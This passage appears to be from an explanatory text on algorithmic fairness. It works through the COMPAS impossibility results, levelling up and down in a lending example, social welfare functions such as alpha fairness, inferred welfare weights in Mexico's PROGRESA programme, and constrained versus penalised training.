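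Individual fairness rests on the moral idea that like cases deserve like treatment, which *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) connects with Aristotle's view of justice as consistency. The difficulty is agreeing on the distance measure d. In a hiring example, *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) bases the distance on features such as job experience, dividing the gap between two candidates by the largest gap in the data. Someone still has to decide that experience counts, and how much. Dwork and colleagues want the measure to be public and open to revision, and expect a regulator or a civil rights organisation to propose it. Individual fairness therefore suits fields with a shared sense of which cases are alike, such as medicine. It closes gaps between groups only if the groups are already similar by the chosen measure, which A and B are not.

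### Why the rates cannot all match

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that scores American defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as White people to have a high-risk score. Northpointe, the developer, replied that high-risk defendants of both races reoffended at similar rates. Chouldechova reanalysed 6,150 of the cases and confirmed both findings. She also showed that when two groups reoffend at different overall rates, an imperfect score cannot have equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates and equal rates of reoffending among high-risk defendants in both groups.

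Take a group of N people, of whom a share r, the *base rate*, will reoffend. The program flags some share of these people, the true positive rate or TPR, which makes r × N × TPR correct flags. Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of all flags that are correct. For each correct flag there are then (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − r) × N people who will not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

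FPR = [r/(1 − r)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose PPV is 0.8 and TPR is 0.7 in two groups of a thousand people each. At a base rate of 0.5, the program correctly flags 350 of the 500 who will reoffend and wrongly flags 87.5 of the 500 who won't, or 17.5 per cent. At a base rate of 0.3, it correctly flags 210 of 300 and wrongly flags 52.5 of 700, or 7.5 per cent. Retraining cannot remove this gap while the other two rates stay equal. The designer could raise the second group's false positive rate to 17.5 per cent, but the second group's PPV would fall to 0.63, and a judge would have good reason to take flags for that group less seriously.

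In the COMPAS data, the base rates were 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for White defendants. With equal PPV and TPR, the formula gives a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual gap was wider because COMPAS also labelled a larger share of the Black defendants who reoffended as high risk. The factor of 1.6 is the ratio of the two groups' odds, r/(1 − r), so a small difference between high base rates can have the same effect as a larger difference in the middle of the range. The loan applicants' base rates of 84.5 and 77 per cent produce the same factor.

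Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, before anyone applies a cutoff. They asked for calibration within each group, an equal average score among people who turn out positive, and an equal average score among those who turn out negative. Call the two averages x and y. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

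r × x + (1 − r) × y = r

in both groups. Rearranged, this is y = r × (1 − x + y). If the two groups have different values of r, the equation can hold for both only when y = 0 and x = 1, which means that every score is a correct certainty.

That leaves two exceptions, equal base rates and perfect prediction. A yes-or-no rule is slightly less restricted. If every flag is correct, the formula gives every group a false positive rate of zero, even if the program misses some people it should have flagged. Accepting approximate equality helps only a little. Kleinberg and colleagues show that all three conditions can nearly hold only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

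The choice between requirements also affects who gains. Suppose the bank adopts predictive parity, which requires the same share of approved borrowers to repay in each group. That share is now 90.7 per cent in A and 87.5 per cent in B. The bank could lower A's share to 87.5 per cent by approving another 18 people in A, each with a 0.75 probability of repaying, at a cost of 4.5. It would then have approved 88 people in A and 40 in B, so the requirement would have widened the gap in approvals even if it was adopted because B was getting too few loans.

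### Equal approval rates by two routes

Demographic parity at least requires B's approval rate to rise relative to A's, but the bank can achieve this in two ways. It can approve 30 more people in B, taking them from the 40 at 0.75, which philosophers call *levelling up*. Or it can refuse the 30 people in A at 0.85, which is *levelling down*.

| Rule | Approved in A | Approved in B | Bank's payoff | Utility in A | Utility in B | Applicants' total |
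|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit maximisation | 70 | 40 | 52.5 | 57 | 30 | 87 |
| Levelling up | 70 | 70 | 45 | 57 | 45 | 102 |
| Levelling down | 40 | 40 | 45 | 36 | 30 | 66 |

Each extra loan in B loses the bank 0.25 and each extra refusal in A forgoes 0.25, so either option costs the bank 7.5. Applicants gain 15 from the extra loans but lose 21 from the extra refusals. Both options satisfy demographic parity, since each makes the approval rates equal, and the bank has no reason here to prefer either.

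Small changes in the bank's costs would give it a reason to prefer one option. If a default cost it 5 instead of 4, a profit-maximising bank would approve the same 110 people, but levelling up would cost it 15 and levelling down 3. If a default cost 3.5, levelling up would cost 3.75 and levelling down 9.75. If a regulator imposed demographic parity and left the rest to the bank, the bank's margins would determine whether 30 people in B gained a loan or 30 people in A lost one.

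Equal opportunity also leaves open whether to level up or down. The same 30 approvals in B, or the same 30 refusals in A, bring the two groups' approval rates among repayers to within half a percentage point of each other. Levelling up still leaves other rates unequal, with 54 per cent of B's defaulters getting loans compared with 42 per cent of A's. It also doesn't equalise benefit. The applicants in B end up with 45 and those in A with 57, because the new loans are riskier for the people who take them.

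### What equal rates leave out

Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, showed that a similar problem can arise during training. They studied support vector machines, which separate approvals from refusals with a straight boundary, and trained them to make few errors while keeping a measure of disparity between groups below a limit ε. A smaller ε is a stricter fairness requirement. They tracked who was approved and who was refused as ε shrank, and defined a group's welfare as the share of its members who were approved.

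As expected, tightening the limit never helped the developer, but it did not steadily help either group. Over some ranges, a stricter limit raised the developer's loss without changing the decision about anyone. At other points, someone lost a favourable decision and nobody gained one. On the Adult dataset, a standard set of American census records used to predict who has a high income, the welfare of men and women rose and fell irregularly as the limit tightened, and some of the "fairer" models were worse for both groups than less fair ones. Hu and Chen conclude that anyone who always prefers the fairer model will sometimes violate the *Pareto principle*, which says that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, society should too.

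The proof shows that stricter fairness can hurt everyone, but not how large the harm is in a typical system. Its measure of welfare is also crude, because it counts every favourable decision as a gain, including a loan to someone who will default, and gives no weight to how one group fares relative to another. Still, levelling down in the lending example plainly has the same defect, since the bank and group A lose and nobody in group B is better off.

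Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, object that most of these requirements let the decision maker's aim pass as fair without examination. The requirements compare people of equal "merit", and merit means whatever the decision maker wants to predict. If an employer could predict productivity perfectly and hired everyone who was worth the wage, its hires would automatically satisfy predictive parity.

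One of their examples can be reduced to four job applicants. Two belong to a group whose members already have an income of 1, and two to a group whose members have no income. One person in each group is productive, and a job adds 1 to anyone's income. With a subsidy for hiring from the poorer group, the employer hires both of its members and the productive person from the richer group, so the four incomes become 1, 1, 1 and 2. Only half of the hires from the poorer group are productive, so predictive parity fails. Without the subsidy, the employer hires only the two productive people, predictive parity holds, and the incomes are 0, 1, 1 and 2. The example leaves out the subsidy's cost to taxpayers, but it shows how a fairness requirement that covers only the hiring decision can count against a policy that reduces income inequality.

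Kasy and Abebe also ran a version of this with the COMPAS data. They estimated how many days defendants would spend in jail under the real scores, under scores moved one point down for Black defendants and one point up for White ones, and under scores that predicted reoffending perfectly.

| Scores | Black high-risk defendants who reoffend | White high-risk defendants who reoffend | Black–White gap in average jail time | Spread of jail time (middle half of defendants) |
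|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted by race | 67% | 55% | 12.2 days | 23.8 days |
| Actual | 64% | 60% | 23.5 days | 25.0 days |
| Perfect prediction | 100% | 100% | 23.0 days | 59.9 days |

Predictive parity improves from row to row. The racial gap in jail time nearly doubles at the first step and then stays about the same, while the spread among all defendants jumps at the second step. Kasy and Abebe acknowledge that the jail figures depend on the strong assumption that nothing outside the recorded features affected both a defendant's score and their time in jail.

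### Whether equality matters whatever the total

A defender of equal treatment can accept all of this arithmetic and still deny that it settles the matter. On this view, a court that detains innocent people from one group more often than from another wrongs those people, and a lower total of jail days doesn't excuse it. Fairness is then a limit on how the decision maker may pursue good totals, not a way to raise them. Dwork and colleagues design their rule as such a limit. They assume that nobody can trust the firm making the decisions, so they let it maximise whatever it likes within a constraint that no amount of profit can override. Outsiders can also check such a constraint more easily than a welfare total, which depends on utilities that the firm might estimate to suit itself.

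Some egalitarians go further and hold that inequality is bad in itself, so levelling down improves things in one respect even when it benefits nobody. They can also question the Pareto argument, which assumes that people care only about their own loan. Someone in B might mind belonging to a group that the bank turns away more often. Hu and Chen themselves accept that a sum of utilities does not capture every reason to limit inequality.

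*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) reviews the philosophical and legal case for levelling down and concludes that developers of fair algorithms have not done the thinking needed to justify it. The paper also argues that levelling down can cause harms such as stigma and a loss of solidarity, and that it misses a chance to help the people whose treatment prompted the complaint. This seems right for loans. The complaint in B was about too few loans, and refusing 30 people in A does not address it. The defence of strict equality is stronger for punishments and basic rights, where a large part of what people are asking for is to be treated as equals. Even there, a court would need an unusual reason to equalise its errors by detaining more innocent people from the group it wrongly detains less often.

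Most of the welfare critique applies to equality as the *only* requirement, so the two sides are closer than they look. The bank could adopt demographic parity along with a rule that neither group's approvals may fall, which would rule out levelling down but still allow levelling up. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) describes a more general solution. It treats each fairness rate as an average utility that rests on an implicit assumption. Demographic parity, for example, assumes that a loan is worth the same to someone who will default as to someone who will repay. A designer can replace that assumption with the actual benefits and harms to the people affected, and can also replace "make the groups equal" with another principle, such as "make the worst-off group as well off as possible". By that standard, levelling up improves on the original rule because it raises group B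 from 30 to 45, while levelling down brings no improvement.

### Matching the requirement to the decision

Choosing a requirement starts with checking the outcome record. Every requirement except demographic parity and individual fairness uses Y, so any flaws in Y affect them too. If the police arrest people in one neighbourhood more readily for the same conduct, recorded reoffending partly reflects where people live, and error rates that are equal when measured against that record will not be equal when measured against actual reoffending. The remedy is a better target, as it was for the hospital. Where none exists, demographic parity is easier to defend.

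A bank doesn't observe whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it can compute predictive parity from its own records but not equal opportunity or equal false positive rates. To compute those, it would have to estimate how many refused applicants would have repaid, or lend to a few below the cutoff to find out. Demographic parity can be computed without outcomes, but someone still has to decide whom to count. Rosenfeld and Xu point out that a school can admit equal shares of its applicants from each group and still fail a minority whose members don't apply.

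With trustworthy outcomes, the choice depends mostly on which mistake does the most harm and who suffers it:

- If the decision hands out a benefit and the main harm is in refusing people who would do well, use equal opportunity.
- If it imposes a burden and the main harm falls on people who did nothing to deserve it, use equal false positive rates.
- If the system produces a score for a person to interpret, insist on calibration, and then check separately what that person does with the score.
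- If people agree on what makes two cases alike, add individual fairness, which protects against arbitrary choices inside a group.

Because the requirements conflict, a designer should enforce one or two and report the others. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite checklist, however long, can certify a model as fair, because two groups can match on every item and still differ in some respect that the list omits. It also finds that approximate fairness remains possible, which is a reason to set a tolerance rather than demand exact equality. One well-known tolerance, the "80% rule" from the legal literature, compares the lower approval rate with the higher. The bank's ratio is 40 to 70, or 57 per cent. Sixteen more approvals in B would raise it to 80 per cent, and the bank would lose 4 while the applicants gained 8.

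A report on any fairness requirement should give each group's approvals and total benefit before and after the requirement is applied. The remaining gap alone doesn't show whether the worse-off group gained or the better-off group lost.

Some questions of fairness cannot be settled from statistics on scores, outcomes and groups alone. Hardt and colleagues constructed two imaginary lenders for which these statistics are identical. One uses group membership, or a stand-in such as the language an applicant speaks at home, to improve its predictions. The other uses only wealth, which affects repayment directly and differs between the groups. Many people would call the first lender discriminatory but hesitate to say the same of the second. Telling the two apart requires knowing how the features come to be linked with repayment.

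That knowledge may also suggest a remedy outside the decision rule. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) argues for moving from formal fairness, which considers only the decision, to substantive fairness, which also considers the social conditions around it. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, doubts that an algorithm's statistics are more than loosely connected to what happens to people, and would examine the organisation that uses it. If applicants in B default more often because their wages arrive irregularly, a flexible repayment schedule could raise their chance of repaying. Raising that chance from 0.75 to 0.85 for 30 of them would give both groups 70 approvals and increase the bank's profit by 7.5, before the cost of running the scheme.

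## Choosing a social welfare function

A designer doesn't need a formula to justify a repayment schedule that helps group B and also earns the bank more. But most changes to a decision rule help some people at the expense of others, so the designer has to decide how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. A social welfare function does this by combining everyone's welfare into a single number. Economists have proposed several such functions, and they can rank the same options differently even when a choice affects only two people.

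### Three policies for two people

Suppose a designer must choose among three policies that affect Ana and Ben. The policies give them utilities of (10, 2), (6, 5) and (5.4, 5.2), with Ana's listed first.

| Function | Formula | (10, 2) | (6, 5) | (5.4, 5.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | u₁ + … + uₙ | 12 | 11 | 10.6 |
| Weighted sum, with weights of 1 for Ana and 2 for Ben | w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ | 14 | 16 | 15.8 |
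| Nash welfare | u₁ × … × uₙ | 20 | 30 | 28.08 |
| Generalised Gini, with weights of 2 for the lower utility and 1 for the higher | g₁ × lowest + … + gₙ × highest, where g₁ ≥ … ≥ gₙ | 14 | 16 | 15.8 |
| Maximin | lowest of u₁, …, uₙ | 2 | 5 | 5.2 |

The *utilitarian sum* ranks (10, 2) first. Compared with (6, 5), Ana gains 4 and Ben loses 3, and the sum gives no extra weight to Ben's loss even though he is worse off. *Nash welfare* ranks (6, 5) first because it weights equal percentage gains equally, so one more unit for Ben at 2 counts as much as five more for Ana at 10. *Maximin* considers only the worst-off person. It ranks (5.4, 5.2) first because Ben gets 0.2 more than in (6, 5), and it would do so however much Ana lost, as long as she stayed above Ben.

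The *weighted sum* and the *generalised Gini function* give identical numbers here, but the weighted sum attaches the weight to a person or a characteristic, such as living in a poor district, while the generalised Gini function attaches it to whoever is worst off. If a policy gave Ana 2 and Ben 10, the weighted sum would rise to 22 even though Ana was now badly off, while the generalised Gini function would stay at 14. A weighted sum therefore helps the worst off only if the designer has correctly guessed who they will be.

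All these functions rank levelling up (0.57, 0.45) above levelling down (0.36, 0.30) when applied to the average gains of groups A and B in the lending example. The ordinary Gini coefficient, which measures only inequality, reverses that order because the gains in the second pair are closer together relative to their size. Chen and Hooker (2021), in *Welfare-based Fairness through Optimization*, consider both pure inequality measures and maximin unsuitable for mortgage decisions because the total benefit matters too.

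### Comparing one person's utility with another's

All this assumes that Ana's 6 and Ben's 5 are on the same scale. Utility has no natural unit, however, and if we multiplied all of Ben's numbers by ten, they would describe Ben's own preferences just as well. The same is true if we added 10 to each of them. Either change can alter which policy comes first:

| Function | Original numbers | Ben's numbers × 10 | Ben's numbers + 10 |
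|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | (10, 2) | (5.4, 5.2) | (10, 2) |
| Nash welfare | (6, 5) | (6, 5) | (10, 2) |
| Maximin | (5.4, 5.2) | (10, 2) | (10, 2) |

The sum requires a common unit, so that we can compare Ben's loss with Ana's gain, but it doesn't matter where each scale starts. Maximin requires comparable levels, so that we can identify who is worse off. The generalised Gini function requires both. Nash welfare doesn't need a common unit, but it does need a meaningful zero for each person. In the lending example, a refused applicant has a utility of 0, so a single refusal makes the whole product zero, and Nash welfare would favour approving everybody for no good reason. Chen and Hooker's mortgage formula avoids the zeros by starting from what each applicant would have without the loan, but the choice of starting point then affects the ranking.

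The economist Kenneth Arrow held that comparing utilities between people "has no meaning", as *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) recounts. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) tabulates the classic results, which show that without any such comparisons, no social welfare function satisfies the standard conditions, including the Pareto principle. *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* (2026) also rejects these comparisons when deciding which households with their own electricity generation must cut their output, and runs into the same impossibility.

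Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue that the most promising way out is to allow comparisons of well-being between people. Money is a common substitute, and *From Benefit-Cost Analysis to Social Welfare* (2024) describes it as the yardstick for harms and improvements of every kind. But simply adding up money counts an extra peso for a rich household the same as one for a poor household, though most people think the poor household gains more from it.

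A designer rarely needs to know the exact exchange rate between two people's utility scales. Suppose one unit on Ben's scale is worth k units on Ana's. The sum then ranks (10, 2) first if k is below 1.33, (6, 5) if k is between 1.33 and 3, and (5.4, 5.2) if k is above 3. A designer who is confident that k is about 2 can therefore choose (6, 5) without knowing k precisely. However, multiplying Ben's utility by 2 has the same effect as giving Ben a weight of 2, so an official can present a political preference as a measurement, or the reverse.

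### One parameter for inequality aversion

A single formula, which Chen and Hooker call alpha fairness, links three of the functions:

W = [u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)] / (1 − α), or log u₁ + … + log uₙ when α = 1

At α = 0 this is the sum. At α = 1 it ranks outcomes as Nash welfare does, and as α grows without limit it approaches maximin. If one person is half as well off as another, an extra unit for the poorer one counts 2^α times as much, which is twice as much at α = 1 and four times as much at α = 2.

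For Ana and Ben, (6, 5) ranks first at every α from about 0.34 to about 10.3. At α = 10.3, a unit given to one person counts more than a thousand times as much as a unit given to someone twice as well off, so (5.4, 5.2) ranks first only under an extreme concern for the worst off. Two officials who favoured α = 0.5 and α = 5 would choose the same policy despite disagreeing about principle.

*Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (Heidari, Ferrari and colleagues, 2018) sets out the conditions that lead to this family. Welfare must rise when everyone is better off, must not depend on people's names, and must change smoothly. The ranking must not depend on anyone whom a choice leaves unaffected, and it must stay the same when everyone's benefit is multiplied by the same number. The generalised Gini function breaks the condition about unaffected people, because their place in the order from worst-off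 to best-off can change the weights of everyone else. Repeated decisions call for further conditions. For α above 0, welfare also rises whenever utility moves from a better-off person to a worse-off one without reversing their positions. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (2021) adopts this "transfer principle" as its guarantee of fairness. Such transfers leave the plain sum unchanged.

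Chen and Hooker admit that a bank would struggle to justify any particular α to its applicants. They offer an alternative in which everyone within a distance Δ of the worst-off person counts as disadvantaged and gets priority:

W = (n − 1)Δ + the sum over people of max(uᵢ − Δ, lowest utility)

A loan officer can explain Δ more easily, but the function's first choice switches abruptly from (10, 2) to (5.4, 5.2) as Δ rises past 1.6. The compromise (6, 5) never ranks first, because only the lowest utility counts among people within Δ of one another. Chen and Hooker acknowledge this weakness and suggest also considering the second-lowest utility, then the third-lowest, and so on.

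### Choosing from behind a veil of ignorance

In one argument for inequality aversion, the designer must choose a policy without knowing which of the affected people they will be. Behind this *veil of ignorance*, the designer cannot favour themselves. The economist John Harsanyi concluded that a rational person would assume an equal chance of being anyone and pick the highest average utility, which favours (10, 2). The philosopher John Rawls used the same thought experiment but refused to gamble on such odds, and accepted inequality only where it improves the position of the worst off. The veil guarantees impartiality, but the choice of function still depends on how a person behind it should treat risk.

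Heidari and colleagues give the occupant equal odds and a moderate dislike of risk. In their model, people receive benefits, such as a predicted salary, and the utility of a benefit b is b^(1−α), with α between 0 and 1. If we read Ana's and Ben's numbers as benefits and set α at 0.5, each utility is the square root of the benefit. The average utilities are 2.29 for (10, 2), 2.34 for (6, 5) and 2.30 for (5.4, 5.2), so the compromise, (6, 5), ranks first. This works only if the numbers are benefits. Harsanyi's utilities already include each person's attitude to risk, so taking their square roots would count it twice. Ben's position also differs morally from that of a gambler who loses, because the gambler at least agreed to the bet.

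Heidari and colleagues use an example with five people to show why they measure welfare instead of inequality. One model gives everybody a benefit of 0.8, and the other gives benefits of 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. An inequality measure ranks the first model higher, though four people are clearly better off under the second and the other person loses only 0.02. Their welfare measure ranks the second higher. Maximin ranks the first higher, which may be a reason to keep α moderate.

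They then put the measure into training as a floor. For a model that predicts a number, such as a salary, they define a person's benefit as the prediction minus the true value, plus 1. The learning algorithm minimises the usual squared error, subject to

average of (prediction − true value + 1)^(1−α) ≥ τ

where τ is the lowest acceptable level of welfare. For a linear model this is a *convex* problem, meaning that any solution that cannot be improved by small steps is the best one overall, so standard software can solve it efficiently and exactly. It is convex because benefit rises in a straight line with the prediction while utility rises more and more slowly with benefit. For yes-or-no predictions, the designer can assign any benefit to each of the four combinations of prediction and truth. Heidari and colleagues chose 0 for someone wrongly given the bad label, 1 for a correct prediction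 and 1.5 for someone wrongly given the good one.

They tested the method on the COMPAS data and on a dataset of crime rates in American communities. Accuracy fell as the floor or the aversion to risk rose. Inequality among individuals and the gaps between groups in error rates fell steadily as the floor rose. This happened because the constant term in the fitted models, which raises everyone's prediction by the same amount, kept growing with τ. On the communities data, the gap between groups in average prediction shrank at first but later returned to its original size, because adding the same amount to everyone does not change that gap.

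This is good evidence that a welfare floor can reduce inequality without any inequality constraint, but the setting made it easy. Favourable predictions were unlimited, and only the loss of accuracy discouraged giving them to everyone. A bank with a fixed budget could not meet the floor by being generous to all its applicants. The welfare total also counted only benefits to the people being judged, so it left out harm to victims of anyone wrongly labelled low-risk.

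### Where the weights come from

Someone has to choose the weights in a weighted sum. An official can set them directly, like the social planner that Rosenfeld and Xu have in mind. The usual complaint is that this hides a political choice inside a technical formula. Equal weights also hide a political choice, but knowing this isn't enough to decide which weights to use. Two other methods use evidence, either by asking the public or by inferring the weights from officials' past decisions.

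In *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024) study how many past decisions the second method needs. They assume that the official's welfare function is a weighted version of the one-parameter family, and that the data show which of two options the official preferred and how much each person valued each option. The number of comparisons needed to learn the inequality parameter grows with the logarithm of the number of people if the weights are known, and slightly faster than the number of people if the weights must be learned too. Their main test used realistic utilities for 18 people involved in a food-donation service, but they generated the official's judgements from a welfare function they had chosen. The algorithm estimated the weights more accurately when there were more judgements and less noise. Its estimates of the inequality parameter varied more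 when the chosen function was strongly averse to inequality. The test therefore shows that the method can recover values from consistent decisions, but real officials may not decide consistently.

### What a Mexican aid programme valued

In *What Do Policies Value?*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) inferred the welfare weights implied by a real programme's ranking of households. PROGRESA, which Mexico launched in 1997, paid poor households an average of 197 pesos a month, then about 20 dollars. Officials ranked households by a poverty score. A household could rank high because the programme gave its welfare more weight, or because it would gain more from the money. Ranking a household that would gain 2 ahead of one that would gain 3 implies that the first household's weight is at least 1.5 times the second's. The reverse ranking is consistent with equal weights, or even with a larger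 weight on the household that would gain 2.

To separate the two explanations, the researchers first estimated each household's gains. Of 506 villages, 320 had been chosen at random to join in 1998, while the other 186 waited until 2000. By comparing the two sets, Björkegren and colleagues predicted how much the transfer would change consumption, children's sick days and missed school days for each type of household. They then modelled the value of including a household as

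weight × (1 + b₁ × change in log consumption + b₂ × change in sick days + b₃ × change in missed school days)

The weight depends on income, household size, whether the household is indigenous, and the age and education of its head. The 1 represents the value of the transfer regardless of its effects. Finally, they searched for the weights and b's that made the actual ranking of 7,767 households most likely, allowing for random error.

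The search also requires assuming that some traits that predict gains do not affect the weights, since otherwise the weights alone could explain any ranking. Björkegren and colleagues assume that officials did not care about fine details of a household's make-up, such as how many women aged 20 to 34 lived there, although these details help predict who gains.

They also surveyed more than 400 Mexican residents in 2023, asking them to choose which kinds of household should have priority. Converted from logarithms into multipliers, the results are:

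| Characteristic | Priority in the 1999 ranking | Implied weight, 1999 | Implied weight, 2003 revision | Residents' weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | 1.83 | 0.84 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| Twice the income | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| One more household member | 1.12 | 1.11 | 1.09 | 1.02 |
| Head finished middle school | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.94 |

The 1999 score ranked indigenous households well ahead of otherwise similar ones, but they also gained much more from the transfers, especially in consumption. Once the model accounts for these gains, their implied weight drops below 1. The drop is more reliable than the exact figure. When the researchers measured consumption in pesos instead of logarithms, the weight was above 1, though still much smaller than the ranking alone would imply. The revised 2003 score moved all four weights closer to what residents would say twenty years later.

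By this estimate, the programme also gave more weight to consumption than the households did. Economists call that paternalism, and the survey found support for it, although residents gave more weight to children's health than the programme had. VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026) suggests that one possible motive was a worry that parents were spending too little on their children.

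Björkegren and colleagues then used their estimates to work out which households other values would have favoured. Equal weights would have moved indigenous households further up the list. Valuing only schooling would have favoured richer and smaller households, and cut missed school from 0.169 to 0.146 days per child a month. Using residents' values would have slightly improved average consumption, health and attendance together, so the actual list was not on the Pareto frontier for those three averages.

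The weights are the values that would justify the ranking, but they don't reveal what officials were thinking. Officials had built the score to predict which households were poor, before anyone had measured who gained most, and the weights might well have surprised them. Some of the apparent weight on consumption could also come from need that officials noticed and the survey missed. The results cover only poor villages, and only households with both a young child and one of school age.

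Still, estimating the values implied by an existing policy is the best answer to the complaint about hidden politics. PROGRESA's poverty score contained political values that were hard to see, and estimating them gave people something specific to dispute. VoxDev proposes that a local group could do the same for a planned vaccine allocation and take the results to a public hearing. Copying inferred weights into a new system without that dispute is dangerous because they would carry over the old programme's mistakes along with its values.

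### When a higher total wrongs someone

The sum, Nash welfare and maximin all depend only on how well off people end up, not on who owned what, who consented or who was innocent. Suppose Ana and Ben start with welfare levels of (6, 5). If Ana takes something that belongs to Ben and they move to (10, 2), welfare rises under the sum but falls under Nash welfare and maximin. If Ben instead takes something of Ana's and they move to (5.4, 5.2), welfare rises under maximin, so inequality aversion doesn't rule out theft.

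The economist Amartya Sen showed that the problem affects any ranking that follows the Pareto principle, not only sums, as the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Solomonic Judgment vs. Sophists, Economists and Calculators* explains. Suppose each person may decide at least one private matter, such as what to read. If people also have preferences about one another's private matters, everyone may prefer an outcome that these individual rights rule out. A designer then has to give up either these rights or the unanimous preference.

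Utilitarians reply that theft usually lowers total welfare once the fear and mistrust it causes are counted. But Ben's claim then depends on how upset other people are. A firmer reply is to apply the welfare function only to policies that respect people's rights. Chen and Hooker's general formulation allows this, because it maximises welfare over a set of permitted decisions, and the designer can exclude some decisions before comparing the rest. A court could rule out detaining anyone who has not been charged, whatever the gain in public safety, and use a welfare function to choose among the remaining policies. It would still have to decide which rights to protect without relying on a welfare function, since none can settle that question.

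## Adding the objective to the training of a decision rule

A bank that has settled on a fairness requirement or a welfare function still has to get it into the software that approves loans. Its engineers can do this in four ways:

- *Change the data.* They reweight or relabel past cases before training, for example by counting repaid loans in group B more heavily.
- *Add a penalty.* They charge the rule for each unit of unfairness or lost welfare, and train it on the payoff minus the charge.
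- *Add a constraint.* They maximise the payoff, but only among rules that meet a stated limit, such as a gap in approval rates of at most 5 percentage points.
- *Adjust the thresholds.* They train for the payoff alone and then move the cutoffs that turn scores into decisions.

Researchers call a method *pre-processing* if it changes the data, *in-processing* if it adds a penalty or constraint to training, and *post-processing* if it sets new thresholds (*Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds*, 2023). These methods differ less than their names suggest, since a constraint often produces the same rule as a penalty, and in the lending example both have the same effect as a new threshold.

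### The trade-off weight in the lending example

Suppose the bank cares about its applicants' gains as well as its profit. It adds the two together after multiplying the applicants' part by a *trade-off weight*, λ (lambda), which is how many units of payoff one unit of the applicants' utility is worth. The bank then approves an applicant when

(5p − 4) + λ(2p − 1) ≥ 0, which is the same as p ≥ (4 + λ)/(5 + 2λ)

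At λ = 0 this gives the old cutoff of 0.8. At λ = 1, where a unit for an applicant counts as much as a unit for the bank, the cutoff falls to 5/7, or about 0.71.

| λ | Cutoff | Approved in A | Approved in B | Bank's payoff | Applicants' utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 0.80 to 0.75 | 70 | 40 | 52.5 | 87 |
| 0.5 to 5 | 0.75 to 0.60 | 90 | 80 | 37.5 | 117 |
| Above 5 | 0.60 to 0.50 | 100 | 100 | 7.5 | 123 |

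The decisions change at only two values of λ. A loan to someone at 0.75 costs the bank 0.25 and gives the applicant 0.5, so it becomes worth making when λ reaches 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. A loan to someone at 0.60 costs the bank 1 and gives the applicant 0.2, so λ has to reach 5. Two managers who favoured weights of 1 and 4 would therefore approve the same people, but moving λ from 0.4 to 0.6 changes 60 decisions.

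The value of λ also depends on the units. If the engineers started recording profit in hundreds of dollars instead of dollars, they would have to divide λ by 100 to keep the same policy. The bank can therefore learn very little from a weight copied from another lender's system.

### From a constraint to a penalty

Managers may find it more natural to set a floor, such as "earn as much as possible, but give applicants a total of at least 100". To solve this problem, a mathematician writes down its *Lagrangian*, which adds the constraint to the objective:

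L = bank's payoff + λ × (applicants' utility − 100)

L can be seen as the score in a game where one player picks the decision rule to make L high and an opponent picks λ, which can't be negative, to make L low. If the rule falls below the floor, the bracket is negative, and the opponent can push L down without limit by raising λ. If the rule exceeds the floor, the opponent does best with λ = 0. The first player therefore has to meet the floor and then earn as much as possible, which was the original problem.

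*Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* (Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) uses this argument to connect constraints with penalties. When profit and welfare are both averages over people, and the designer may approve some people by lottery, it makes no difference which player moves first. So there is some fixed λ at which the best rule under the constraint also maximises profit + λ × welfare. The paper writes this objective as a weighted average, with weight α on welfare and 1 − α on profit, so λ = α/(1 − α).

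With a floor of 100, the λ for the lending example is 0.5. Profit maximisation already gives applicants 87, and the cheapest way to add 13 is to approve 26 of the 60 people at 0.75, which leaves the bank with 46. Raising the floor to 101 would cost the bank another 0.5, so λ is also the profit the bank loses for each unit added to the floor. Once the floor passes 117, the bank has already approved everyone at 0.75, and each further unit costs it 5.

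At λ = 0.5, the penalty leaves the bank indifferent about all 60 people at 0.75, and only the floor sets the stopping point at 26.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, think this loss is serious when a requirement is not negotiable. A constraint states a level that outsiders can check, and anyone who relaxes it must change that level openly. A developer who lowers a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement, but can describe the change as routine tuning. Ramirez et al. accept penalties for softer preferences that have no natural threshold.

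Finding the right weight can also be expensive, because each guess takes a full training run. In one example that Ramirez and colleagues reproduce, developers needed seven runs to find the penalty that removed half of a neural network's connections. Their alternative is to let λ move during training. For a floor, the update is

new λ = old λ + step size × (floor − current level), or zero if that is negative

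In the lending example, with a floor of 100 and a step size of 0.02, λ goes from 0 to 0.26 and then to 0.52. At that point the rule approves everyone at 0.75, utility rises to 117, and λ drops back to 0.18. λ keeps swinging, but over many rounds the rule approves the people at 0.75 about 43 per cent of the time, or 26 out of 60. Larger systems can swing too, and developers often have to damp the updates.

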